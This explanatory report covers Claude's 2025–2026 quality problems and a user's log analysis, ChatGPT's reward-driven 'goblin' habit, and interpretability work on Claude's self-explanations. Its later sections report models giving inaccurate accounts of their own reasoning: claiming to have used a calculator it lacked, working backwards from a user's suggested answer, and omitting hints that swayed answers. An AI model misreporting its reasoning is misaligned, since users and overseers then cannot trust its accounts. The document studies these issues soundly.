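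The first was a routing error. From 5 August, the service mistakenly sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens, and those requests got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how the service distributed requests sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went there.

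Users contradicted one another because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. Suppose everyone sent 50 requests during that worst hour. If the service picked a server at random for each request, a typical user would have about eight requests go to bad servers, and only about one user in 6,000 would have none. If each user stayed with one server throughout, 16% of users would have all 50 requests go to a bad server and 84% would have none. The real routing was somewhere in between. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

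So one programmer could find Claude useless while a colleague noticed nothing, and both could be describing their experience accurately. Neither could have estimated the overall error rate from their own failures, because one person's requests weren't independent samples of the service. The rate also varied by platform, with the error affecting 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's at its peak and fewer than 0.0004% on Google's.

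The second bug began on 25 August, when a faulty configuration on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might include a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Users could recognise this bug more easily than the other two, since a badly worded prompt wouldn't explain a stray Thai word.

The third bug was in the software that draws the next token, which saved time by using an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. In 2024 Anthropic had noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, because parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, and the two could rank different tokens first. Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025 engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a worse fault. For certain batch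 sizes, the approximate method returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on its small model Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, and even with all its records it couldn't be certain which models the bug had affected.

Anthropic also wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". But batch sizes vary with traffic, so a bug that appears only at some batch sizes could make answers worse at certain hours. A user who noticed worse answers at busy times might therefore have been right, even if they were wrong to think it was deliberate.

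### An analysis of 6,852 log files

The complaints of 2026 were mostly about Claude Code, which reads and edits files on a programmer's computer. VentureBeat reports that on 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, filed a public complaint that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. TechRadar quotes her as saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

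Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis behind the complaint to Ben Vanik, who published it in full under his user name in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The analysis covers 6,852 log files from 30 January to 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a search.

Its main measure is how many times Claude read a file for each edit it made. A programmer who edits code without reading the surrounding code is likely to break something. Vanik found 6.6 reads per edit between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Between the same two periods, the share of edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the rate at which he interrupted Claude rose from 0.9 to 5.9 times per 1,000 tool calls.

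Vanik also wanted to know how much Claude reasoned before it acted. For each stretch of reasoning, the logs store a text and a long string called a signature, but the text began to disappear from his logs on 5 March and was gone by 12 March. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that the signature holds the encrypted reasoning and the text is only a summary. In 7,146 cases where both were present, the signature's length accounted for 94% of the variation in the text's length (r = 0.971).

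Vanik used the signatures to estimate that the median stretch of reasoning was about 2,200 characters until 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after 12 March. He concluded that Claude was working badly because Anthropic had cut its reasoning, and that the decline happened as the reasoning text disappeared.

### Anthropic's two replies

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He wrote that hiding the text changed only what users saw, not how Claude reasoned, and saved the time needed to produce the summaries. But two other changes had affected the reasoning. On 9 February, with the launch of the model Opus 4.6, Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* explains that this sets the amount of reasoning by how difficult the model judges the task to be. On 3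 March, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort to medium.

On 23 April the company went further. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes:

1. On 4 March (a day later than in Cherny's account), Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
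2. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning. It fixed this on 10 April.
3. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final answer. It removed the line on 20 April, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so the model can see why it made its previous choices. Engineers wanted to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but the program mistakenly deleted it again at every later turn of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do, much as GPT-5.6 Sol had in the harness for ARC-AGI-3. The deletions also stopped the service from reusing stored work, so each request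 used more of the customer's allowance.

Users had complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, forgot things, repeated itself and used up their allowances too quickly. The changes on Anthropic's list could cause all of these problems, and Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Users were right that the product had got worse, but this doesn't show that Vanik had found the cause.

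### What the dates rule out

The table sets Vanik's weekly figures beside the known changes:

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January (logs from 30 January) | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Lower default effort; text starts to disappear |
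| 9 March | 2.2 | Text completely hidden |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Caching bug |
| 30 March (logs to 1 April) | 1.6 | |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that the postmortem doesn't confirm everything in the analysis, but that the symptoms closely match the three causes. The dates match less well. The line in the system prompt can't have affected Vanik's figures, because his logs end two weeks before Anthropic added it. The caching bug overlaps with only the last week of the logs. Reads per edit had already fallen from 6.3 to 3.2 before Anthropic lowered the default effort, the third cause.

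Hiding the reasoning text doesn't explain the decline either, and Vanik's own estimates support Cherny on this. Vanik estimated the median length of the reasoning at about 560 characters just before the text disappeared and about 600 afterwards. If Anthropic had cut the reasoning when it hid the text, the second estimate should have been lower.

Cherny suggested that the missing text had probably influenced the analysis, but that doesn't explain Vanik's main finding. The estimated length of the reasoning fell by two thirds in February, when the logs still contained all the text, and Vanik could estimate later lengths from the signatures. Oddly, the estimates didn't fall when the default effort dropped in March, which should have shortened the reasoning. Vanik may have chosen his own effort setting, or the relationship between signature and reasoning may have changed. Nobody outside Anthropic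 could check the second possibility once the text was gone.

A change to the display can still lead to worse work. One user told Cherny that they read the reasoning to stop Claude when it was heading in the wrong direction. Without the text, such a user notices a mistake only after Claude has made it, even if Claude makes no more mistakes than before.

### How good the evidence in the logs is

Vanik's baseline is only two weeks of good work at the start, because he had lost most of his January logs (he says Claude deleted them). The report lists 72 edits to unread files in those weeks, or 6.2% of all edits, which implies about 1,160 edits in total. The same calculation gives about 14,900 edits for the bad period in March. A baseline of 1,160 edits is large enough to rule out simple chance, but edits within a session resemble each other, and two weeks may cover only a few kinds of work.

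The ratio also seems to vary a lot for other reasons. It fell from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the first week of February, both within what Vanik calls the good period. This 3.5-fold drop is slightly larger than the one from 6.6 to 2.0 that he attributes to Claude getting worse. The first figure comes from only three days, perhaps spent mostly on reading unfamiliar code. But if the ratio can drop this far while Claude is working well, a later drop isn't enough to show that Claude has got worse.

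Vanik also changed how he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March he expanded to ten projects, with five to ten or more sessions at a time, some of which started further agents. New projects may need more writing and less reading, and someone supervising ten sessions has less time to guide each one. Comparing the same project before and after would have removed some of this difference, but the report doesn't break down reads per edit by project. The expansion can't explain the mid-February fall, which came before it.

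The report also claims that Claude made 80 times as many requests to Anthropic's servers in March as in February, but its own figures make this very doubtful. It counts 5,608 prompts from Vanik in February but only 1,498 requests. A prompt normally requires at least one request, and these tasks would have taken many, so the February request logs must be incomplete. Missing data could account for most of the apparent increase.

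Perhaps the most quoted evidence was a script that searched Claude's messages for phrases such as "should I continue" and "known limitation", and made Claude keep working when it found one. It triggered 173 times between 8 and 25 March and, according to the report, never before. But Vanik built the script because Claude had begun to use such phrases, and he added each one after an incident, so the count was bound to show an increase. Some of the phrases also have legitimate uses. Claude would trigger the script even by correctly describing something as an "existing bug".

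A fairer test would be to search the February logs for the same phrases and divide the count by the number of messages. Vanik made a similar comparison for Claude's reversals, such as "oh wait" and "let me reconsider", which rose from 8.2 to 21.0 per 1,000 tool calls. This is better evidence than the script's results, but the same doubts about the baseline and the change of work apply.

Claude wrote the report, as Vanik says at the top. It ends with a note in which Claude asks Anthropic to "give me back my ability to think", while admitting that it can't tell from the inside whether it is thinking deeply. Vanik's logs are real data, but a model that has to document its own decline for a frustrated user may well interpret every number as a sign of decline. Claude also made mistakes. Its counts of the script's 173 triggers add up to 149 by category and 176 by date.

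Asking Claude for an opinion was even less useful. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that when the analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude about the controversy, it attributed the problem to changes to default thinking "across all surfaces including claude.ai". A week later Anthropic listed the affected products as Claude Code, its Agent SDK and Cowork, and claude.ai wasn't among them.

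### Whether Claude was worse in office hours

Many users believed that Claude reasoned less during American working hours, when demand was high. Vanik tested this with the signatures. Until 7 March, the estimated median length of reasoning was 553 characters in working hours and 607 from early evening to early morning, a small difference in the direction users expected. From 8 March the difference reversed, with a median of 589 characters in working hours and 485 outside them.

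The report acknowledges that this doesn't support the simple form of the theory, but then proposes another version, in which Anthropic had begun to ration reasoning according to load. Its evidence is that the highest hourly median was 2.6 times the lowest before 8 March and 8.8 times the lowest afterwards.

The increase comes from two hours with hardly any data. The highest median, at 1 a.m., is based on 13 stretches of reasoning, and the second highest, at 6 a.m., is based on 50. Most other hours have several hundred. Without those two hours, the highest median is 2.6 times the lowest, the same as before. The report also names 5 p.m. as the worst hour, although the figure for 7 p.m. in its table is lower. Chance alone would make some hour the worst, and it is easy to come up with a reason afterwards for Anthropic's servers to be busy then.

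### The fall in February

None of the three changes in the postmortem explains why reads per edit and the estimated length of reasoning had both fallen sharply before March. The change closest in time is the switch to adaptive thinking on 9 February. Anthropic's list doesn't include it, but Cherny gave some reason to suspect it.

Another user had sent Cherny transcripts of five poor sessions. He checked the company's records and reported that every request had used high effort, so the lower default wasn't to blame. Claude hadn't reasoned at all in the turns where it invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off while Anthropic investigated.

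This is a useful clue that only someone with the company's records could have found. But Cherny didn't say how many turns without reasoning Claude got right. If Claude had skipped reasoning in most turns, most of its mistakes would have been in such turns even if skipping it did no harm. The suggested remedy, turning adaptive thinking off, had mixed results. One user found that it made a huge difference, while the user who had sent the transcripts tried it and soon reported further poor sessions.

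The timing doesn't show whether adaptive thinking was the cause, because Anthropic introduced it with a new model. Opus 4.6 might read fewer files than its predecessor with or without adaptive thinking, or Vanik might have finished studying the code by mid-February and started changing it. Claude Code had a setting that turned adaptive thinking off, so anyone with a copy of the old code could have given Opus 4.6 the same twenty tasks with it on and off, several times each, and compared the reads per edit and the quality of the results. Until someone publishes such a test, or Anthropic explains the February figures, the cause remains unknown.

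### Suspicions of deliberate degradation

Some users accused Anthropic of secretly making Claude worse to save computing power. The evidence that spread fastest was weak. On 12 April the operators of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called this proof. According to VentureBeat, the independent researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the first score came from six tasks and the second from thirty. On the six tasks in both tests, the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that change came from a single result.

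Other measurements don't clearly show a decline either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites the security company Veracode, which found that the new Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5, both older models. The head of TrustedSec, another security firm, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That would be strong evidence if the firm had used the same tasks before and after, but Nolan doesn't report whether it did.

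Users had better reasons to think that Anthropic was short of computing power. In late March the company announced that customers would use up their allowances faster at peak hours, and it expected about 7% of users to reach limits they wouldn't have reached before. It told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure. A company short of computing power has a motive to use less of it on each request. Anthropic denied to Axios that it had lowered the default effort for this reason, and wrote in the postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models.

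Part of the disagreement is over what counts as degrading a model. Anthropic says the weights behind its API stayed the same throughout, and nobody has shown otherwise. But it did lower the default effort, knowing from its own tests that this made Claude slightly less capable at most tasks. For someone who never opens the settings, a lower default has much the same effect as a weaker model. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog box, but some missed it. One wrote to Cherny that they had learned of the change only after the quality of Claude's work collapsed, and that putting things right had taken them about a day.

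Claude's behaviour can't show why Anthropic lowered the default effort, because lower effort both shortens the wait and saves computing power. The caching bug is easier to judge, because it made the service repeat work it could have reused, which would have been a poor way to save computing power. The change that contained the bug may still have been meant to save money, as one commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected.

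Anthropic's early response made the suspicion worse. Nolan reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were mostly to blame, and that some users felt "gaslit". Cherny had answered the accusation that Anthropic was secretly degrading Claude with "This is false". That may have been correct, but the caching bug was active when Laurenzo filed her complaint, and users who heard only the denial had good reason to think it applied to the problems they had seen.

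### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

In 2025 Anthropic relied on benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. The benchmarks missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A wrong token may not change the final answer to a test question, but it can break a long piece of work or alarm the reader. The results were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints rose suddenly on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to load balancing, which seemed routine.

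After that, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the servers that customers use. Neither would necessarily have caught the 2026 faults, which were in Claude Code. The caching bug appeared only after a user had left a session idle for more than an hour, and automated tests don't normally pause that long. Many of Anthropic's staff used a different version of Claude Code from the public one. When they tested the public version, an unrelated change to how it displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions. The company took more than a week to find the cause.

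Anthropic's tests of the new line in the system prompt were too narrow. It tried the line for several weeks and found no decline, then ran a broader set of evaluations after the complaints and found the 3% drop in one of them. Outsiders would have had little chance of measuring the drop, because a tracker that runs 50 tasks a day needs about a month to detect a three-point fall reliably, and the line was in use for four days.

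Users couldn't have found the line in the release notes either. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records ten releases of Claude Code between 10 and 18 April, with dozens of changes, but the entries for 16 April don't mention the new limit on length. A user who checked the list to explain a bad week would have found many plausible causes but not the actual one.

The lower default effort was a different kind of failure because tests had detected the drop in quality. Anthropic thought most users would accept slightly worse answers in exchange for shorter waits, but learned from their complaints that many wouldn't. A benchmark could measure answer quality and waiting time, but someone had to ask users which mattered more to them.

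Anthropic wrote the April postmortem itself and had an interest in showing that the faults were accidental, limited and over. It published a figure only for the harm caused by the system prompt, and no independent investigator has checked its records. Some users doubted that the problems had ended. InfoQ describes a Reddit user who claimed that the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

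Outsiders can check parts of the account because Claude Code runs on the user's computer. Its requests to Anthropic contain the effort setting, the system prompt and the instruction that deleted old reasoning. Several users on Hacker News had already found the prompt and edited it. A user who had saved their outgoing requests since January could have seen each of the three changes on the day it reached them. The requests would not have shown the bugs of 2025, which were on Anthropic's servers, or how adaptive thinking decided when to reason.

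## Tracing a verbal habit: the goblins in ChatGPT

Over several versions, ChatGPT developed a habit of comparing things to goblins. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "ovens are filthy little goblins". The habit did little harm, and it was easier to investigate than a complaint that a model has become less intelligent, because a computer can count how often a word appears. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward the company used in training.

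### From a hunch to a count

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's answers for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

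Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the text needs there. They propose measuring the share of responses that contain the expression, and the share in which a reader also judges at least one use unnecessary. Someone who asks about a fantasy game may well need an answer about goblins. A simple word count would also rise if users began to ask about goblins more often, or if answers became longer. OpenAI later identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

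The count is more convincing because the researcher suspected the two words beforehand, so OpenAI didn't pick them from thousands for having the largest increases. But a percentage increase doesn't show how common a word is. A rise from 4 responses in 100,000 to 11 would also be a 175% increase. OpenAI didn't find the words' frequency especially alarming at the time.

Researchers outside AI companies had already used word counts to study language models. Kobak and colleagues (2025, reviewed by Wu and colleagues) looked for words that had become unexpectedly common in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words linked to GPT-3.5's scientific writing. They suspected that training on people's preferences had contributed, but couldn't establish the cause. OpenAI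 could examine its own training to look for the cause of the goblins.

### One response in forty

Mentions of goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users complained of seeing the word in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again, and this time found that the word was especially common in conversations with users who had chosen a particular personality for ChatGPT.

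ChatGPT let users pick from several personalities, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" described a playful and wise mentor, and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, or one in forty, but for 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives

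Nerdy: 66.7/2.5 ≈ 26.7

All other responses: 33.3/97.5 ≈ 0.342

and 26.7/0.342 is about 78. A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. Since a personality stays selected until the user changes it, some people would have met goblins constantly while others hardly saw any.

OpenAI argued that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. This is reasonable, but the concentration alone doesn't show that training was responsible. A prompt that asks for playful language could produce extra mentions of goblins even if nobody had rewarded them. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

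### The reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI next examined its reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that had also produced the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025. It used its coding tool Codex to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. Keeping the task the same matters because tasks that call for goblins might score higher for unrelated reasons.

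One reward that stood out was designed by OpenAI to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words. If the reward had no such preference, the figure should be about 50%. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour, and 21 coin tosses produce 16 or more heads only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though less unlikely if OpenAI compared many rewards and picked out the most striking. The 76.2% is a share of the datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

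The reward may have favoured the general playfulness of these answers rather than the word "goblin". It was meant to favour playfulness, and an answer that calls an oven a goblin is probably playful in other ways too. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them again. Either way, training would have made the word more common, because it reinforces whatever the high-scoring answers contain.

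### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also became more common without it. To find out why, the company tracked mentions of them during training with and without the prompt, and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, using invented numbers, if mentions rose from 20 to 60 per thousand Nerdy responses, they might have risen from 0.25 to 0.75 per thousand other responses. The habit could therefore spread to every personality and still be far more common in one of them.

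OpenAI concluded that the model had carried the habit over from its Nerdy training. The parallel growth fits this explanation, but something else in the same training could have raised both rates. A stronger test would repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and check whether the model still came to mention goblins more often, but OpenAI's account doesn't include one.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on smaller models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), motivated partly by OpenAI's account. They used a single system prompt to train each model on answers that always included the word "goblin", then measured how often it mentioned goblins with that prompt and with others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its responses with the training prompt and in 50.5%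 with others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the gap between the training prompt and others was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

This seems to count against OpenAI's explanation, since the Nerdy prompt also described a playful mentor. But a gap in percentage points can be large even when a habit has spread a little. If goblins appeared in 60% of Nerdy responses and just under 0.8% of the others, the gap would be 59 points and the ratio would still be 78 to 1. By Zhao and colleagues' measure, the habit in ChatGPT might also have counted as narrow.

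Their other experiments suggest that a model's earlier training affects how far a new habit spreads. They first trained models to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained them to be sycophantic with a particular prompt. The sycophancy spread further than it had without the goblin training, and the average gap between the training prompt and other prompts fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. If OpenAI's models already mentioned goblins in ordinary answers, habits they learned with the Nerdy prompt might have spread more easily. The comparison is only suggestive, because these models learned to mention goblins by copying examples, whereas OpenAI's first learned to from rewards.

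Zhao and colleagues also contained the habit by penalising changes, during training, in how the model answered without a system prompt. Llama-3.1-8B then mentioned goblins in 64.0% of responses with the "helpful assistant" prompt but only 6.1% with other prompts.

### Why GPT-5.5 had the habit too

GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. According to OpenAI, the Nerdy reward made goblins more common in the answers that a model generated during training. It says it then used some such answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. A model can pick up a habit this way even if no reward favours it.

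OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show how much of the increase these examples caused. OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them to measure that.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If Nerdy users had moved to other personalities and nothing else had changed, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Riedl, a Northeastern researcher, told Northeastern Global News (2026) that companies commit a whole data centre to training a model for months and have little influence once training starts, so they may not discover an unwanted habit until months later.

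OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company then added an instruction for the model never to mention goblins, gremlins or several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

### What outsiders could have discovered

The instruction was in a file that OpenAI had published with Codex's code, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* was among the articles that drew attention to it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the Wharton reports on prompting. He wrote that companies usually keep system prompts as short as possible, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the instruction. OpenAI confirmed this the next day, then published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone could compare the two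 versions.

Outsiders could also have measured the rise between versions, but this would have taken a lot of work. Suppose the old version used "goblin" in 1 response per thousand and the new one in 2.75 per thousand. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, a tester would need about 9,600 responses from each version. The difference between personalities would have been much easier to detect. If other personalities used the word in 1 response per thousand and Nerdy in 78 per thousand, about 100 responses from each would be enough.

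This test would have had an advantage over OpenAI's traffic figures, because a tester could have given both personalities the same questions. Any difference then couldn't have come from Nerdy users asking about different subjects. But the tester would first have had to suspect the word "goblin" and think of comparing personalities.

She couldn't have found the reward this way, because either a playful prompt or a reward for playful answers would lead to more goblins with the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 also used the word without that personality, so the Nerdy prompt couldn't be the whole explanation. But only OpenAI had the training answers and scores needed to identify the reward, and the fine-tuning data needed to find the reused examples.

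Even people who can read the training data may not foresee its effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automatic search to build small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They showed 64 of these datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to predict a behaviour the data would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right in 86%. The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so people might do better with typical training data. The goblins should have been easier to foresee, because the word itself was in GPT-5.5's data, but someone still had to think of searching for it.

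### Where the first goblins came from

A reward can strengthen a habit only if the model already shows it sometimes. Critics on one forum objected that OpenAI had explained how goblins became more frequent in the model's outputs but not why the model had begun to mention them. One commenter suggested that the habit came from Willison's blog, where he had called GPT-5 his "Research Goblin", but withdrew the idea after learning that people had noticed goblins in April 2025, months before that post.

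Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) gives even earlier dates. The blogger searched saved chats and found "gremlin" on 23 November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and "goblin" on 27 March 2025. Both dates are well before GPT-5.1, where OpenAI's account begins, although OpenAI acknowledges that the habit "may have started earlier". A search of saved chats is better evidence than memory, but one person's chats can't show how common the words were across all users' chats.

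The same dates also count against Wired's suggestion that GPT-5.5 might behave strangely because agent software adds many extra instructions to the prompt. Ace Linguist replied that the creatures had appeared in ordinary chats long before GPT-5.5. The blogger suspected that OpenAI's models had learned them from Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins and gremlins, and noted that OpenAI had reportedly made deals for both sites' data in 2024. The blogger also noticed that the creatures seemed to appear in casual conversation, and had never seen them in Codex, where the blogger always wrote in an authoritative tone. Anyone could test whether tone matters by asking the same questions casually and formally.

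NDTV Profit's *Ghost In The Code* suggests instead that the model associated nerdiness with fantasy fiction and games such as Dungeons & Dragons. This could explain the goblins and ogres, but raccoons and pigeons fit internet humour better. To choose between these guesses, OpenAI could count these words in answers from models it trained before introducing the Nerdy reward, then look for similar phrases in those models' training data.

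## Asking a model how it works: Claude's account of addition

Users puzzled by ChatGPT's goblins could have asked it why it kept mentioning them. People often ask models to explain themselves, especially after a mistake, and they usually get a plausible answer. These answers are self-reports, a term that covers anything a model says about its own workings, knowledge or dispositions. Users can rarely check whether a self-report is accurate, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic checked Claude's account of how it did a simple sum by examining its activations as it worked.

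### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, to give 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it described the method that children learn at school:

1. Add the ones: 6 + 9 = 15.
2. Carry the 1.
3. Add the tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which makes the answer 95.

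The activations showed a different procedure, in which two calculations ran side by side. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total had to end in 5. Like many people, Claude had memorised the sums of single digits.

Together these results give 95, with no need to carry a 1. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 leaves only one candidate. The estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85.

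The researchers traced the exchange in which Claude explained its method and found the same two calculations, so the conversation hadn't changed how it added. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, where people describe carrying, and learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights until its answers were correct. Nothing in training required the method to match the explanation.

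An outsider could not easily have told the difference from Claude's mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and so does a model whose estimate is too low. Forgetting to carry can only make an answer ten too low, and only when the ones digits add up to ten or more, whereas a bad estimate could also make it ten too high. But an outsider would need many wrong answers to see this pattern, and models rarely get such easy sums wrong.

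### What the tracing can establish

A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate part of Claude's internal processing using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, then removed the weak connections to leave a readable diagram.

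The diagram describes the imitation, which isn't exact, so the researchers tested the diagram by changing the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the wrong last digit. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91.

They also found the "6 plus 9" feature active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In one, Claude predicted the year 1995 while completing a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal. Replacing the feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the year to 1998. These results are good evidence that Claude calculates the last digit separately.

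They are weaker evidence that Claude did nothing else. The features leave some of its activity unexplained, and the method doesn't trace how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. Claude could have done some carrying in the parts the researchers couldn't see, though nothing suggests that it did.

The addition case shows that an explanation can be fluent and mathematically correct yet describe a method other than the one that produced the answer. It can't show how often Claude's explanations are wrong, because Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying result for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples that had worked.

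### Whether written reasoning mentions a hint

Claude explained how it did the sum after giving the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers could be more reliable, because the answer can depend on it. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues traced cases where Claude's written working matched its computation and cases where it didn't. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, it worked out the root of 64, as it wrote. It couldn't directly calculate the cosine of 23,423, but in one reply it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. In another, it had to multiply that cosine by 5, and the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8.

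A user could have discovered this without seeing the activations. When the researchers suggested different answers, Claude's reasoning on the cosine problem led to whichever one they suggested, but on the square-root problem it reached the correct answer regardless.

Larger experiments use the same idea. Researchers ask a model questions with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, select the cases where the hint changed its answer, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

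A later test, *Lie to Me* (2026), found a very different figure for R1, which acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time. The paper gives three likely reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the service providing R1 may have updated the model, and the language model that judged the reasoning counted more kinds of statement as acknowledgement. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as on the model being tested.

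The difference matters to someone who reads a model's reasoning to check for outside influence. Suppose hints determine 30% of a model's answers, and it never mentions a hint it didn't use. If it mentions 39% of the hints it used, hints determined 21% of the answers whose reasoning mentions no hint. If it mentions 74.8%, they determined 10% of those answers.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models that don't reason at length. R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both date from early 2025, so these rates may not apply to 2026 models. Users may also see only a summary of the reasoning, as in Claude Code, and the summary can leave out a cue that the reasoning mentioned.

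### Naming a disposition and predicting an answer

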